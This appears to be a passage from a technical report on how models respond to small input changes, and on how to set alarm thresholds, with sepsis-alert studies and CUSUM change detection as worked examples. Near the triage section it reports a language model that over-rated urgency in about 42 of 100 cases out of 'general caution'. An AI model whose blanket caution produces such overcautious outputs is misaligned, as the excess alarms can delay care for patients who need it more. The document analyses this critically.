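The change in log-probability is thus at most the size of the gradient times the size of the change in representation. Suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and a rewording moves the representation by (3, 4), with length 5. The log-probability changes by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, which is the maximum (0.5 × 5), and the probability is multiplied by about 12. If a rewording instead moves the representation by (4, −3), which also has length 5, the log-probability changes by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

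Shrinking the gradient would make the model less responsive to both signal and noise. A selective model has to represent equivalent prompts similarly, or with differences only in directions that don't affect the answer.

Liu and Chu tested 11 small open models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice data sets. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the bound rose even though the gradient shrank. Within each family, models with higher average bounds also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Typing errors moved the representation further than spacing and punctuation errors did, and paraphrases moved it least.

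They conclude that language models move the representations of equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they examined moves those of same-class pictures closer together. That comparison is doubtful. They scaled every representation in the image classifier to length 1, which limits the distance between any two to 2. The distance of 70 in the language model shows that they did not do this there, so some of the growth may come from longer representations in later layers. Their approximation is also meant for nearby points and may not hold at that distance. In addition, a high bound on the change in output allows a large change but does not cause one. Their better evidence for a causal link comes from an experiment in which forcing the two representations to match at a chosen layer consistently reduced prompt sensitivity.

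Models can also be unstable internally while giving the same answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, calculated by masking words in every possible way. In its case studies, 60% to 80% of the important contributions reversed or changed greatly in size after a trivial change to the template, even though the answer stayed the same. Masked sentences are unlike anything a user would type, so it is unclear how much this matters in use. Across 50 open models, sensitivity by this measure was lower in larger models and in those fine-tuned to follow instructions. Worked examples in the prompt also reduced it.

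### Training a model to ignore changes

Adversarial training targets over-sensitivity directly. For each training example x with label y, the program searches within a radius ε for the altered input that gives the model the greatest loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss there. The quantity it minimises is the average over examples of

max ℓ(f(x′), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

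where ℓ is the usual loss for a wrong or uncertain answer. Where a change within the radius alters the right label, this trains the model to miss it, which is the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues proved. It also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that the stability it produces often doesn't carry over to natural disturbances.

TRADES, a variant from 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

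loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)), over the same x′.

KL measures how far the model's probabilities for x′ differ from those for x, and is zero when they are identical. When the weight β is 0, this is ordinary training. Raising β makes the model more stable within the radius but usually somewhat less accurate. A large β can also make the model under-sensitive, because the second term penalizes it for responding to any change within the radius, including changes that matter.

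Randomized smoothing is applied mainly when the model is used. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the model gives most often. Developers usually train the model on noisy copies too, so that it can classify them. If the model gives the winning class to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, no change to the input smaller than σ·z(p) can alter the result, where z is the conversion used earlier for d′. With σ = 0.25 and p = 84%, this limit is 0.25.

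The guarantee covers both harmful and harmless changes, so smoothing reduces over-sensitivity but can also hide small, real signals. In the example of the three warning signs, taking the most common answer over randomly altered copies would remove the alarm. Peters and colleagues' best noisy predictor is this kind of majority answer, so a model trained on bad records may learn a smoothed function even if nobody intended it to.

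Consistency training replaces the radius with a list of equivalent inputs, such as paraphrases. This suits text better, where distance is a poor guide to meaning. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, tests one version, called PPCL. Its loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · (average divergence between the outputs for each pair of phrasings).

The divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The method makes the model less over-sensitive to the kinds of rewording in the list. It can cause under-sensitivity if some of the "paraphrases" change the meaning, or if the model becomes consistent by responding less to everything.

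### Why a consistency penalty needs a second term

The last of these risks is easiest to see in a small example with three records from the vital-signs specification. Record x is the original, x′ has the same readings under renamed columns, and in x″ the patient's oxygen saturation has fallen from 96% to 91%. The model's output f is a risk between 0 and 1. A consistency penalty for the first two records is

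C = (f(x) − f(x′))².

A model that gives every patient the same risk has C = 0, the lowest possible value. A useful model that gives 0.10 for x and 0.12 for x′ has C = 0.0004, so it scores worse on this measure than a model that makes no use of the patient's data.

The specification also calls for a minimum rise when oxygen falls. If that minimum is 0.20, the second term can be

P = (max(0, 0.20 − (f(x″) − f(x))))².

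P is zero when the risk rises by at least 0.20, and positive otherwise.

| Model | f(x) | f(x′) | f(x″) | C | P | C + P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Selective | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Over-sensitive | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The total is zero only if the first two risks are equal and the third is at least 0.20 higher, which no constant model can achieve. P alone would not be enough either, since the over-sensitive model satisfies it. With equal weights, the constant model still has a lower total than the over-sensitive one. A hospital that considers missing a fall in oxygen worse than reacting to column names should give P more weight.

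Real training also includes the ordinary loss on labelled examples, which normally prevents a completely constant output but may do little to preserve the response to a rare signal. If few training patients have low oxygen, a model that responds less to oxygen may raise its ordinary loss only slightly while greatly reducing a heavily weighted consistency penalty.

### Training on pairs whose answer changes

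The second term needs pairs of inputs that differ slightly but require different answers. For text, people can write them by making the smallest edit that changes the correct label. They might turn "a well-made and often lovely depiction of the mysteries of friendship" into "a clumsy and rarely lovely depiction of the mysteries of friendship" and label the new version negative.

No special loss is necessary here. The developer can add both versions to the training data and use the ordinary one:

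−log p(positive | original) − log p(negative | edited).

If a model gives both versions the same probability, its total loss is lowest, at about 1.39, when that probability is one half. The pair also weakens misleading features such as "friendship". That word now appears once with each label, so responding to it helps on one version and hurts on the other, and only the edited words can separate the two.

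Edited pairs mainly reduce under-sensitivity to the features that people edit, and can reduce reliance on accidental features. They can also create new errors. If most edits insert "not", the model may learn to react to that word even where it doesn't affect the answer. Including edits of similar size that don't change the label makes that shortcut less useful. The pairs also take a lot of work, because someone has to check each new label.

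Kim and colleagues avoid the manual work with feature contrastive learning. Their program makes two copies of each input, disturbing the least useful features in one and the most useful in the other, as measured by the contextual utility described earlier. An added loss pulls the first copy's representation towards the original's and pushes the second copy's away. With this loss, the film-review classifier responded to "well-made" and hardly at all to "friendship". Because estimates of utility are unreliable early in training, Kim and colleagues add the loss only after several passes through the data.

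Rewarding sensitivity in general is cruder. Peters and colleagues built a case in which the true function and a much less sensitive one fitted the noisy data almost equally well, and transformers learned the less sensitive one. When a term rewarding sensitivity was added to the loss, they learned the true function, but only if the term's weight was within a narrow range. In another case, where the less sensitive function fitted the noisy data much better, transformers typically still failed to learn the true function at many weights of the term. Such a term also doesn't distinguish signal from noise, so outside a controlled experiment it could easily make a model over-sensitive.

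### Results on language models in 2026

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a model whose answer changes under harmless rewording should at least express doubt. Their score for an input is S − λH. S is the average divergence between the model's output for the input and for reworded versions of it, and H is the entropy of the output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several answers. A positive score means that the answer is less stable than the model's confidence implies. Their training loss is

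ℓ + α · (divergence between rewordings) + β · max(0, S − λH).

On question answering, they report these results:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy after rewording | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.2% | 61.8% | 0.142 |
| Adversarial | 73.1% | 69.8% | 0.157 |
| Sensitivity-uncertainty alignment | 74.8% | 73.1% | 0.058 |

Accuracy after rewording fell to 68.1% without the divergence term and to 70.2% without the last term, so both terms seem to contribute. But these figures deserve little weight, because the paper names neither the model nor the data sets. Its proof that a low score limits the worst-case error is also wrong, because it replaces the largest divergence with the average one, which is smaller, and reverses an inequality involving the entropy.

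The loss shares a weakness with the consistency penalty in the worked example. A model that always gives the same output has S = 0, which makes both added terms zero. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that their score does not detect cases where the meaning changes but the output stays the same, and they rely on more diverse training data to address this failure.

Sadrieh's comparison is much easier to check. It covers four base models, two with about a billion parameters or fewer and two with 8 billion. Sadrieh trained them on 48 data sets, each with several human-written phrasings of the task, and tested them on 11 data sets containing kinds of tasks not in the training data.

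The main measure was how much a model's score on one question varied between phrasings. It left out questions that the model failed under every phrasing, since a model that is always wrong would count as perfectly consistent. Averaging across questions can hide this variation. If one phrasing works only for question A and another only for question B, both phrasings average 50%, even though the result on each question depends entirely on the phrasing. Sadrieh estimates that, on average, 54% of the variation was of this kind, which choosing the best overall phrasing would not remove.

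PPCL was unreliable. It was the best method on every measure for Llama3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single phrasing. Sadrieh attributes this to consistency that did not transfer to new tasks. The weight λ may have contributed, since Sadrieh chose it using only one of the four models. CoIN pulls together the representations of different phrasings of one question and pushes apart those of questions with different answers. It was steadier than PPCL but seldom better than simpler training. Its loss rules out giving every input the same representation, but the questions it pushes apart are separate examples, so it doesn't teach the model that a small edit can matter.

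Shuffling all the phrasings into the training data, without an extra loss term, gave some of the highest accuracies. Models trained this way scored 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than models trained on a single phrasing, on a measure of overlap with the reference answer. Some of that gain may come from their additional training steps.

The largest reduction in variation came from changing how training combines the phrasings. Each phrasing produces its own gradient, a proposed adjustment to every parameter. In Llama3.2-1B, at least two phrasings gave opposite adjustments for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the adjustments reduced their size by about a fifth. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest adjustments, picks the direction with the greater total for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three phrasings give +3, +1 and −2, an ordinary average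 is +0.67, while Prompt-TIES gives +2.

On the two small models, this method roughly halved the variation between phrasings compared with the other methods. It lowered accuracy somewhat on Llama3.2-1B but not on Qwen3-0.6B. The advantage disappeared on the 8-billion-parameter models, possibly because Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters in those models, and adjustments to these parameters may not work well when combined one parameter at a time.

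Sadrieh also examined six questions on which the shuffled-phrasing version of Llama3.2-1B had been especially inconsistent. The Prompt-TIES version gave the same answer to every phrasing of four of them, though one of those four answers was wrong. Because Sadrieh picked the questions for that earlier inconsistency, some improvement was likely anyway. The tests varied only the phrasing, so they cannot show whether the steadier models still change their answers when an edit changes the question's meaning.

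## Setting an alarm threshold from costs and base rates

A model that responds to the right changes still usually produces only a score or a probability, so someone has to decide how high it must be before staff receive an alarm. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, a short calculation from the costs of a false alarm and a missed signal gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost.

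### The cost rule

Suppose a model gives a patient a probability p of developing sepsis. Let C_miss be the cost of staying silent when sepsis is coming and C_FA the cost of a false alarm, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·C_FA. Silence is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p·C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

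p·C_miss > (1 − p)·C_FA,

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to put a money value on either. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, and if a miss is as bad as 100, the threshold is 1/101, or 1.0%.

In practice, correct decisions also have costs, such as the time a nurse spends on a true alarm. The rule still works if C_miss is the extra cost of a miss over a hit, and C_FA is the extra cost of a false alarm over a correct silence.

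The base rate doesn't appear in this formula because a calibrated probability already includes it. It becomes visible when one starts from the evidence in the score. With b for the base rate and LR for the likelihood ratio, Bayes' rule gives

p / (1 − p) = LR × b / (1 − b),

so the alarm should sound when

LR > (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − b) / b.

At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 patients without sepsis for each one with it. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, an alarm is worthwhile only if the patient's score is at least 4.95 (99/20) times as probable in a patient with sepsis as in one without. At a base rate of 10%, the figure drops to 0.45 (9/20), so an alarm can be worthwhile even when the score is mild evidence against sepsis.

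### Ten thousand patients

The table applies the rule to 10,000 patients and a detector with a d′ of 2, which is better than the Boston sepsis model's 1.46. Scores form a bell curve around 0 for patients without sepsis and around 2 for patients with it. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio at a score of x is then e^(2x − 2), so the best score threshold is 1 + ½ ln(LR), where LR is the minimum likelihood ratio from the formula above.

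| Base rate | A miss equals | Probability threshold | Score threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 false alarms | 4.8% | 1.80 | 58 | 42 | 356 | 14% |
| 1% | 100 false alarms | 1.0% | 0.99 | 84 | 16 | 1,583 | 5% |
| 10% | 20 false alarms | 4.8% | 0.60 | 919 | 81 | 2,466 | 27% |

If a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold in the first row does as much harm in total as about 1,200 false alarms, even though it misses 42 of 100 cases. The threshold in the second row would do as much harm as about 1,900, only slightly less than the 2,000 for never raising an alarm.

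Moving from the first row to the second finds 26 more patients and adds 1,227 false alarms, or about 47 for each extra patient. The cost rule applies to the next case to be found, and at a score of 1.80 finding that case already adds 20 false alarms. The average in the first row is only six false alarms per hit, so a hospital that looked at this average might underestimate how many false alarms a lower threshold would add. When the scores are not calibrated probabilities, hospitals can still set a threshold by lowering it step by step on past records and stopping when each additional hit adds more false alarms than they would accept to avoid a miss.

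The third row has the same costs and probability threshold as the first, but a much lower score threshold. A ward with a base rate of 10% that copied the threshold of 1.80 from elsewhere would miss 421 of its 1,000 cases instead of 81. Such differences in base rate are common. Wong and colleagues studied four American health systems in 2026 and found that the share of encounters with sepsis ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. If all four valued a miss equally, the system with the lowest rate would need evidence 3.4 times as strong as the system with the highest rate to raise an alarm.

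### When many false alarms are the right design

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, no other threshold would serve this detector's users better than the one in the second row, even though its precision is only 5%. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a detector is bad or that its threshold was set carelessly. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses the same reasoning to explain why the body so often produces panic, pain, coughing or vomiting when there is little danger. These responses usually do little harm compared with failing to respond to a real threat, so a well-regulated body will often respond needlessly.

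In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%. The cost rule gives the same threshold: fleeing uses 100 calories even when the lion is real, so a miss is 9,900 calories worse than a hit, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is 1%.

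Nesse concludes that 99% of the animal's responses will be false alarms, but this is true only of noises exactly at the threshold. The animal also flees from louder and closer noises, which more often come from lions. In the second row of the table, where the threshold is almost the same, 95% of alarms are false.

Better information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety, as Nesse points out, so the principle is no reason to accept a poor detector. If d′ in the second row rose from 2 to 3, the best threshold would give about 666 false alarms instead of 1,583, and 7 misses instead of 16.

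The argument also fails when the response is expensive or harmful. *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* discusses immune responses that can injure the patient. Drugs that restrain the immune system have mostly been useless or harmful in sepsis and severe viral infections, apart from corticosteroids in severe COVID-19. This suggests that harmful overreactions are rarer than doctors had supposed, though the paper accepts that they happen. In a hospital, how much a false alarm matters depends on what staff do next. Sending a nurse to look at a patient takes a few minutes, while giving intravenous fluids may seriously harm a patient on dialysis. A hospital could therefore use a low threshold for a bedside check and a higher one for starting treatment.

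Nesse's formula also assumes complete protection, which few medical treatments provide. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Similarly, if fleeing saved the animal only half the time, it should flee at a 2% chance of a lion instead of 1%.

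Finally, the rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful, however many came before it. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* models how animals respond to warnings, first with fixed payoffs like these and then with energy reserves that fleeing uses up. An animal that keeps fleeing has less time to eat and less energy for the next escape. Similarly, hospital staff have limited attention, so the thousandth false alarm of the month may do more harm than the first.

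### Thresholds without a single cost scale

Many people are unwilling to say how many false alarms a missed case of sepsis is worth. One alternative is to set a limit on the false-alarm rate and catch as many events as possible without exceeding it. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved that a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the highest hit rate for any such limit.

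The approach suits a hospital that knows how many alarms its staff can handle but not how harmful a miss is, and the approach needs no estimate of the base rate. It also has an advantage against an attacker. In the mathematical model in *Detection Games under Fully Active Adversaries*, a defender with enough data can derive the best rule from the false-alarm limit without knowing which attack to expect.

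A limit on the false-alarm rate still implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the implied ratio changes with the base rate. For the detector in the table, a limit of 5% puts the score threshold at 1.64. At a base rate of 1%, that threshold gives 64 hits, 36 misses and 495 false alarms, and it is the best choice only if a miss is as bad as about 27 false alarms. At a base rate of 10%, it is the best choice only if a miss is as bad as about 2.5 false alarms. A hospital that applied the same limit to two groups with these base rates would be treating a miss in the low-risk group as eleven times as bad as one in the other group, probably without intending to. Fixing the hit rate causes a similar problem. When Wong and colleagues set it at 60% in all four health systems, the false-alarm rate was 4% in one and 17% in another.

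Decision curve analysis keeps the cost ratio but shows the results for a range of values. It uses a measure called net benefit, which Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, compare to a trader's profit after converting currencies. For N patients and a threshold probability t,

net benefit = hits/N − (false alarms/N) × t/(1 − t).

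The threshold here determines both which patients count as positive and how much weight a hit gets relative to a false alarm. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Their example concerns 100 men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer, 25 of whom have a high-grade tumour. Doctors could biopsy all of them, or only the 72 who also test positive for a new marker. The second policy finds 22 of the cancers and causes 50 unnecessary biopsies instead of 75. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit per 100 men is

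- for a biopsy in all men: 25 − 75/9 = 16.7
- for a biopsy guided by the marker: 22 − 50/9 = 16.4

Using the marker is therefore slightly worse than ignoring it, because the three missed cancers outweigh the 25 avoided biopsies. At a threshold of 20%, where a missed cancer counts as only four unnecessary biopsies, using the marker is better, with a score of 9.5 against 6.25. The two policies score equally at a threshold of about 11%. A decision curve plots these scores across the range of thresholds that doctors consider reasonable, which in this example is 5% to 20%. If one policy is best throughout that range, doctors can choose it without agreeing on exactly how many unnecessary biopsies a missed cancer counts as.

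When the curves cross within the range, as they do here, the best option again depends on the disputed costs. The analysis assumes that people act on the threshold, but Vickers and colleagues admit that an anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low. It also requires calibrated probabilities. If a model divided every predicted risk by 10, a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needed.

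Net benefit can be hard to interpret, so it helps to report the underlying counts too. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* does this for a heart test, giving the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds from 5% to 30%.

Both methods add up errors across all patients without regard to who is affected. In the Boston hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, patients over 69 accounted for 24% of stays but about 61% of the false alarms at a score of 25, while the model missed most of the sepsis cases among patients under 34. A hospital might therefore set a minimum hit rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for each group, because a good average does not help a young patient whose sepsis the system was likely to miss.

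The objection is that such limits can do a lot of harm when base rates differ. Suppose the first and third rows of the table describe two groups in one hospital. The cost rule gives a hit rate of 58% in the low-risk group and 92% in the high-risk group. Raising the low-risk group's hit rate to 92% would find 34 more cases and add about 2,360 false alarms, or 69 for each extra case, although the hospital counts a miss as only 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The system would also raise an alarm for low-risk patients with a 0.5% probability of sepsis but not for high-risk patients with a 4% probability.

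How persuasive this objection is depends on why the groups differ. Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis model's performance in each group closely followed the group's base rate, with no clear sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity mattered independently. In that case, a limit mostly reduces one group's misses by adding false alarms. If the model instead understates one group's risk, the cost rule already requires a correction. Hospitals should check calibration within each group before deciding whether they need separate limits.

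### Sepsis alerts from 2021 to 2026

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the model. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. At a threshold score of 6, the hit rate was 33% and the precision was 12%.

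Patients with an alarm at that threshold thus had a risk of 12%, compared with the average of 7%. The same figures imply a risk of about 6% for patients without an alarm. Following the alarms was therefore better than responding to nobody only if a miss was more than about 7 times as bad as a false alarm, and better than responding to everybody only if it was less than about 16 times as bad. For the second version at the Boston hospitals, with a threshold of 25, the range is about 6 to 68. Far more hospitals could weigh misses against false alarms at a ratio within that range, although the two studies differed in their patients and in how they defined sepsis.

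Epic's higher figures for the first version came partly from a different definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. He considered this too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients, though he said Epic's analysis was not wrong.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much this choice matters. They ran the second version silently during 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in the north-eastern United States, after training it on local records. They then compared its scores with three standard definitions of sepsis:

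| Definition and main use | Base rate | Area under the ROC curve | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1, hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event, public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The definition with the best discriminability did not have the highest precision or the highest base rate, so a hospital has to decide which of these patients it wants to treat early before it chooses a threshold.

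The precision figures come from thresholds that balance the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. Under Sepsis-3, the balanced threshold was a score of 9, which gave a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 19%, and flagged about a fifth of all encounters. Researchers often choose thresholds this way, by maximising the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It seems neutral, but it puts the threshold where the likelihood ratio is 1, which has the lowest cost only if

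C_miss / C_FA = (1 − b) / b.

For all encounters under Sepsis-3, this means a miss is as bad as 33 false alarms. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% of whom developed sepsis, it means a miss is only as bad as 9 false alarms. The balanced threshold for those patients was 18, and it missed 31% of cases. The difference in how a miss is valued comes entirely from the base rate, and no clinical reason supports valuing a miss so much less in the higher-risk group.

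Dutta and colleagues also report a precision of 20% at a hit rate of 60%. Lowering the threshold from that point to the score of 9 would find about 1,300 more cases and cause about 23,000 more false alarms, or roughly 18 for each extra case. A hospital that considers a miss as bad as 10 false alarms should therefore keep the stricter threshold, even though the lower one averages fewer than 8 false alarms per hit.

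The scores cannot be used directly in the cost rule. When Dutta and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as probabilities, the average calibration error under Sepsis-3 was 0.05, or five percentage points. That is larger than the base rate of 2.9%, and the sensible thresholds are only a few per cent. The decision curves showed a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms count for little. The model's precision never exceeded 50% at any threshold, so its alarms are not enough to justify treatments that should begin only when sepsis is more likely than not.

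The second version still performed better than the first at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues compared. It also did better in a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi of 35,076 emergency department encounters, cited by Dutta and colleagues, where its area under the curve was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original. As at the Boston hospitals, though, the burden of false alarms depends on how they are counted. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff would have to evaluate 4 to 8 alarms to find one case of sepsis at any time during the stay, 21 to 35 to find one within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 to find one within 4 hours. The first count is suitable for an alarm that adds a patient to a watch list, but an alarm that calls a doctor to the bedside should be judged by one of the other two.

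Some sepsis cases will be missed at any threshold. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and without a blood count, so they had no reliable score beforehand. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients from their main results, so a hit rate of 60% in those results overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model would catch.

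Hospitals often try to reduce the number of alarms by muting them for some hours after each one. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and calculated that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the total, though precision would stay low. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the area under the curve, measured per prediction, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off early false alarms, and muting can then hide the alarm that would have come in time. Raising the threshold would avoid this problem but cause other misses.

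### What a missed alarm costs

The cost of a miss in the rule is the harm that an alarm would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm of the disease. Doctors recognise many cases of sepsis without an alarm. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the model's correct alarms came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. The benefit of a correct alarm is whatever earlier treatment achieves in those hours. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in mortality, but a hospital would also need to know how often an alarm makes treatment start sooner.

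It is also uncertain how well the model works before doctors suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues conclude that its performance did not fall significantly when they used only earlier scores, which is true for scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But when they used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, another common step in diagnosing sepsis, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 by the Sepsis-3 definition. In a similar comparison by Wong and colleagues, the area under the curve fell by no more than 0.02.

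There is little evidence that the alarms save lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that alerts from the Epic model improve outcomes. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts, and the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate without any patient doing better. Until there are trials, any ratio between C_miss and C_FA for these alerts is partly a guess, and a hospital should check whether other plausible ratios would change its threshold much.

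### Emergency triage

Triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, involves the same trade-off. An October 2026 report that AI could reduce missed critical illness in emergency departments was based on *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies. The report gave figures of 12 to 38 fewer missed cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits.

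Ashour and colleagues calculated these changes from the hit rates and false-alarm rates in a few of the studies; nobody observed them in a hospital. Where a study gave no base rate, they assumed one, typically 5% to 10%. The ranges don't show which number of avoided misses goes with which number of false alarms. Depending on the pairing, each extra case found would come with about 1 to 10 false alarms. That would be a good exchange for almost any emergency department if it held up in practice.

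The cost model suggests that the avoided misses could outweigh the extra false alarms, partly because it assumes that a miss costs more than a false alarm. It also assumes that workload rises in proportion to the number of errors, which may not be true in a crowded department. Its projections for particular groups, including some ethnic minorities and patients with limited English, show fewer misses but leave out the cost of false alarms. These projections rely largely on one before-and-after study without a control group.

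The evidence on discriminability is firmer, though still limited. In four studies of adults, the average area under the curve for predicting critical illness or deterioration was 0.874, and the AI models scored 0.065 to 0.120 higher than conventional triage. A hospital can't work out the number of misses or false alarms from these figures without choosing a threshold. Ashour and colleagues judged only one of the 14 prediction studies to have a low risk of bias, mainly because of weaknesses in the other studies' analyses.

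A system can also make one kind of error far more often than the other even if nobody has set a threshold. INFORMS (2026), the American operations research society, describes a language model that assigned patients to levels of urgency. It chose the correct level in 56% of cases, close to the 59% for people, and rated only 2 of 100 cases as less urgent than they were. If the same 100 cases underlie both figures, it rated about 42 as too urgent. INFORMS attributes this to the model's general caution, and argues that patient safety should come first because underestimating risk can be fatal while overestimating it may only lead to extra tests. But the harm from a false alarm in triage also depends on how many other people are waiting, because a patient wrongly rated as urgent may delay care for someone who needs it more.

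## Telling a lasting change from a passing fluctuation

The cost rule treats each score as a separate decision, but most monitors apply a threshold repeatedly to a stream of readings. Even when nothing is wrong, some readings cross the threshold by chance, and a designer can calculate in advance how often this will happen. Suppose a patient's readings follow a bell curve around a steady level, and an alarm sounds whenever one is more than three standard deviations from that level. Each reading then has a 0.27% chance of setting off a false alarm, or one false alarm every 370 readings on average. If readings come every 15 minutes, as often as the Epic model updates its score, each patient has a false alarm about every four days, and a ward of 30 has about eight a day.

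The same threshold is slow to detect a small, lasting change. If the patient's level rises by one standard deviation and stays there, each new reading has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold, so the alarm takes 44 readings on average, or 11 hours. Most readings are somewhat high from the start of the change, but a rule that tests each reading separately can't detect that pattern.

Statisticians call this task change detection. A popular book co-written by the Caltech mathematician Gary Lorden defines it as "the determination that a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations" (quoted in Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

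### The cumulative-sum detector

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a detector that adds up evidence from successive readings, now known as CUSUM. Let x_t be the reading at time t, in standard deviations above the normal level. The detector starts at S₀ = 0, updates a running total with

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k),

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. A second total does the same for falls.

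In the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains why the formula needs both k and the zero. A plain sum of deviations wanders further from zero over time even when nothing has changed. Subtracting k makes the total drift downwards unless the readings stay above k on average. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a deficit that a later change would first have to offset. The best k is half the size of the shift the designer wants to detect, so it is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

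Here is the calculation for twelve invented readings, with k = 0.5 and h = 4. The third reading is a spike, and from the seventh onwards the level is about one standard deviation higher.

| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_t | 0.2 | −0.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| S_t | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

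The spike lifts the total to 2.7, but three ordinary readings bring it back to zero. After the shift, no reading is higher than 1.8, yet the total climbs at every step and passes 4 at the twelfth reading. A threshold of three standard deviations would instead have raised an alarm for the spike and missed the shift. CUSUM also estimates that the change began at the first reading after the total was last zero, here the seventh.

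A big enough spike can still set off the alarm. A single reading of 4.6 would take the total from 0 to 4.1. If loose sensors often produce such readings, a designer can cap every reading at 3, so that one spike adds at most 2.5 to the total.

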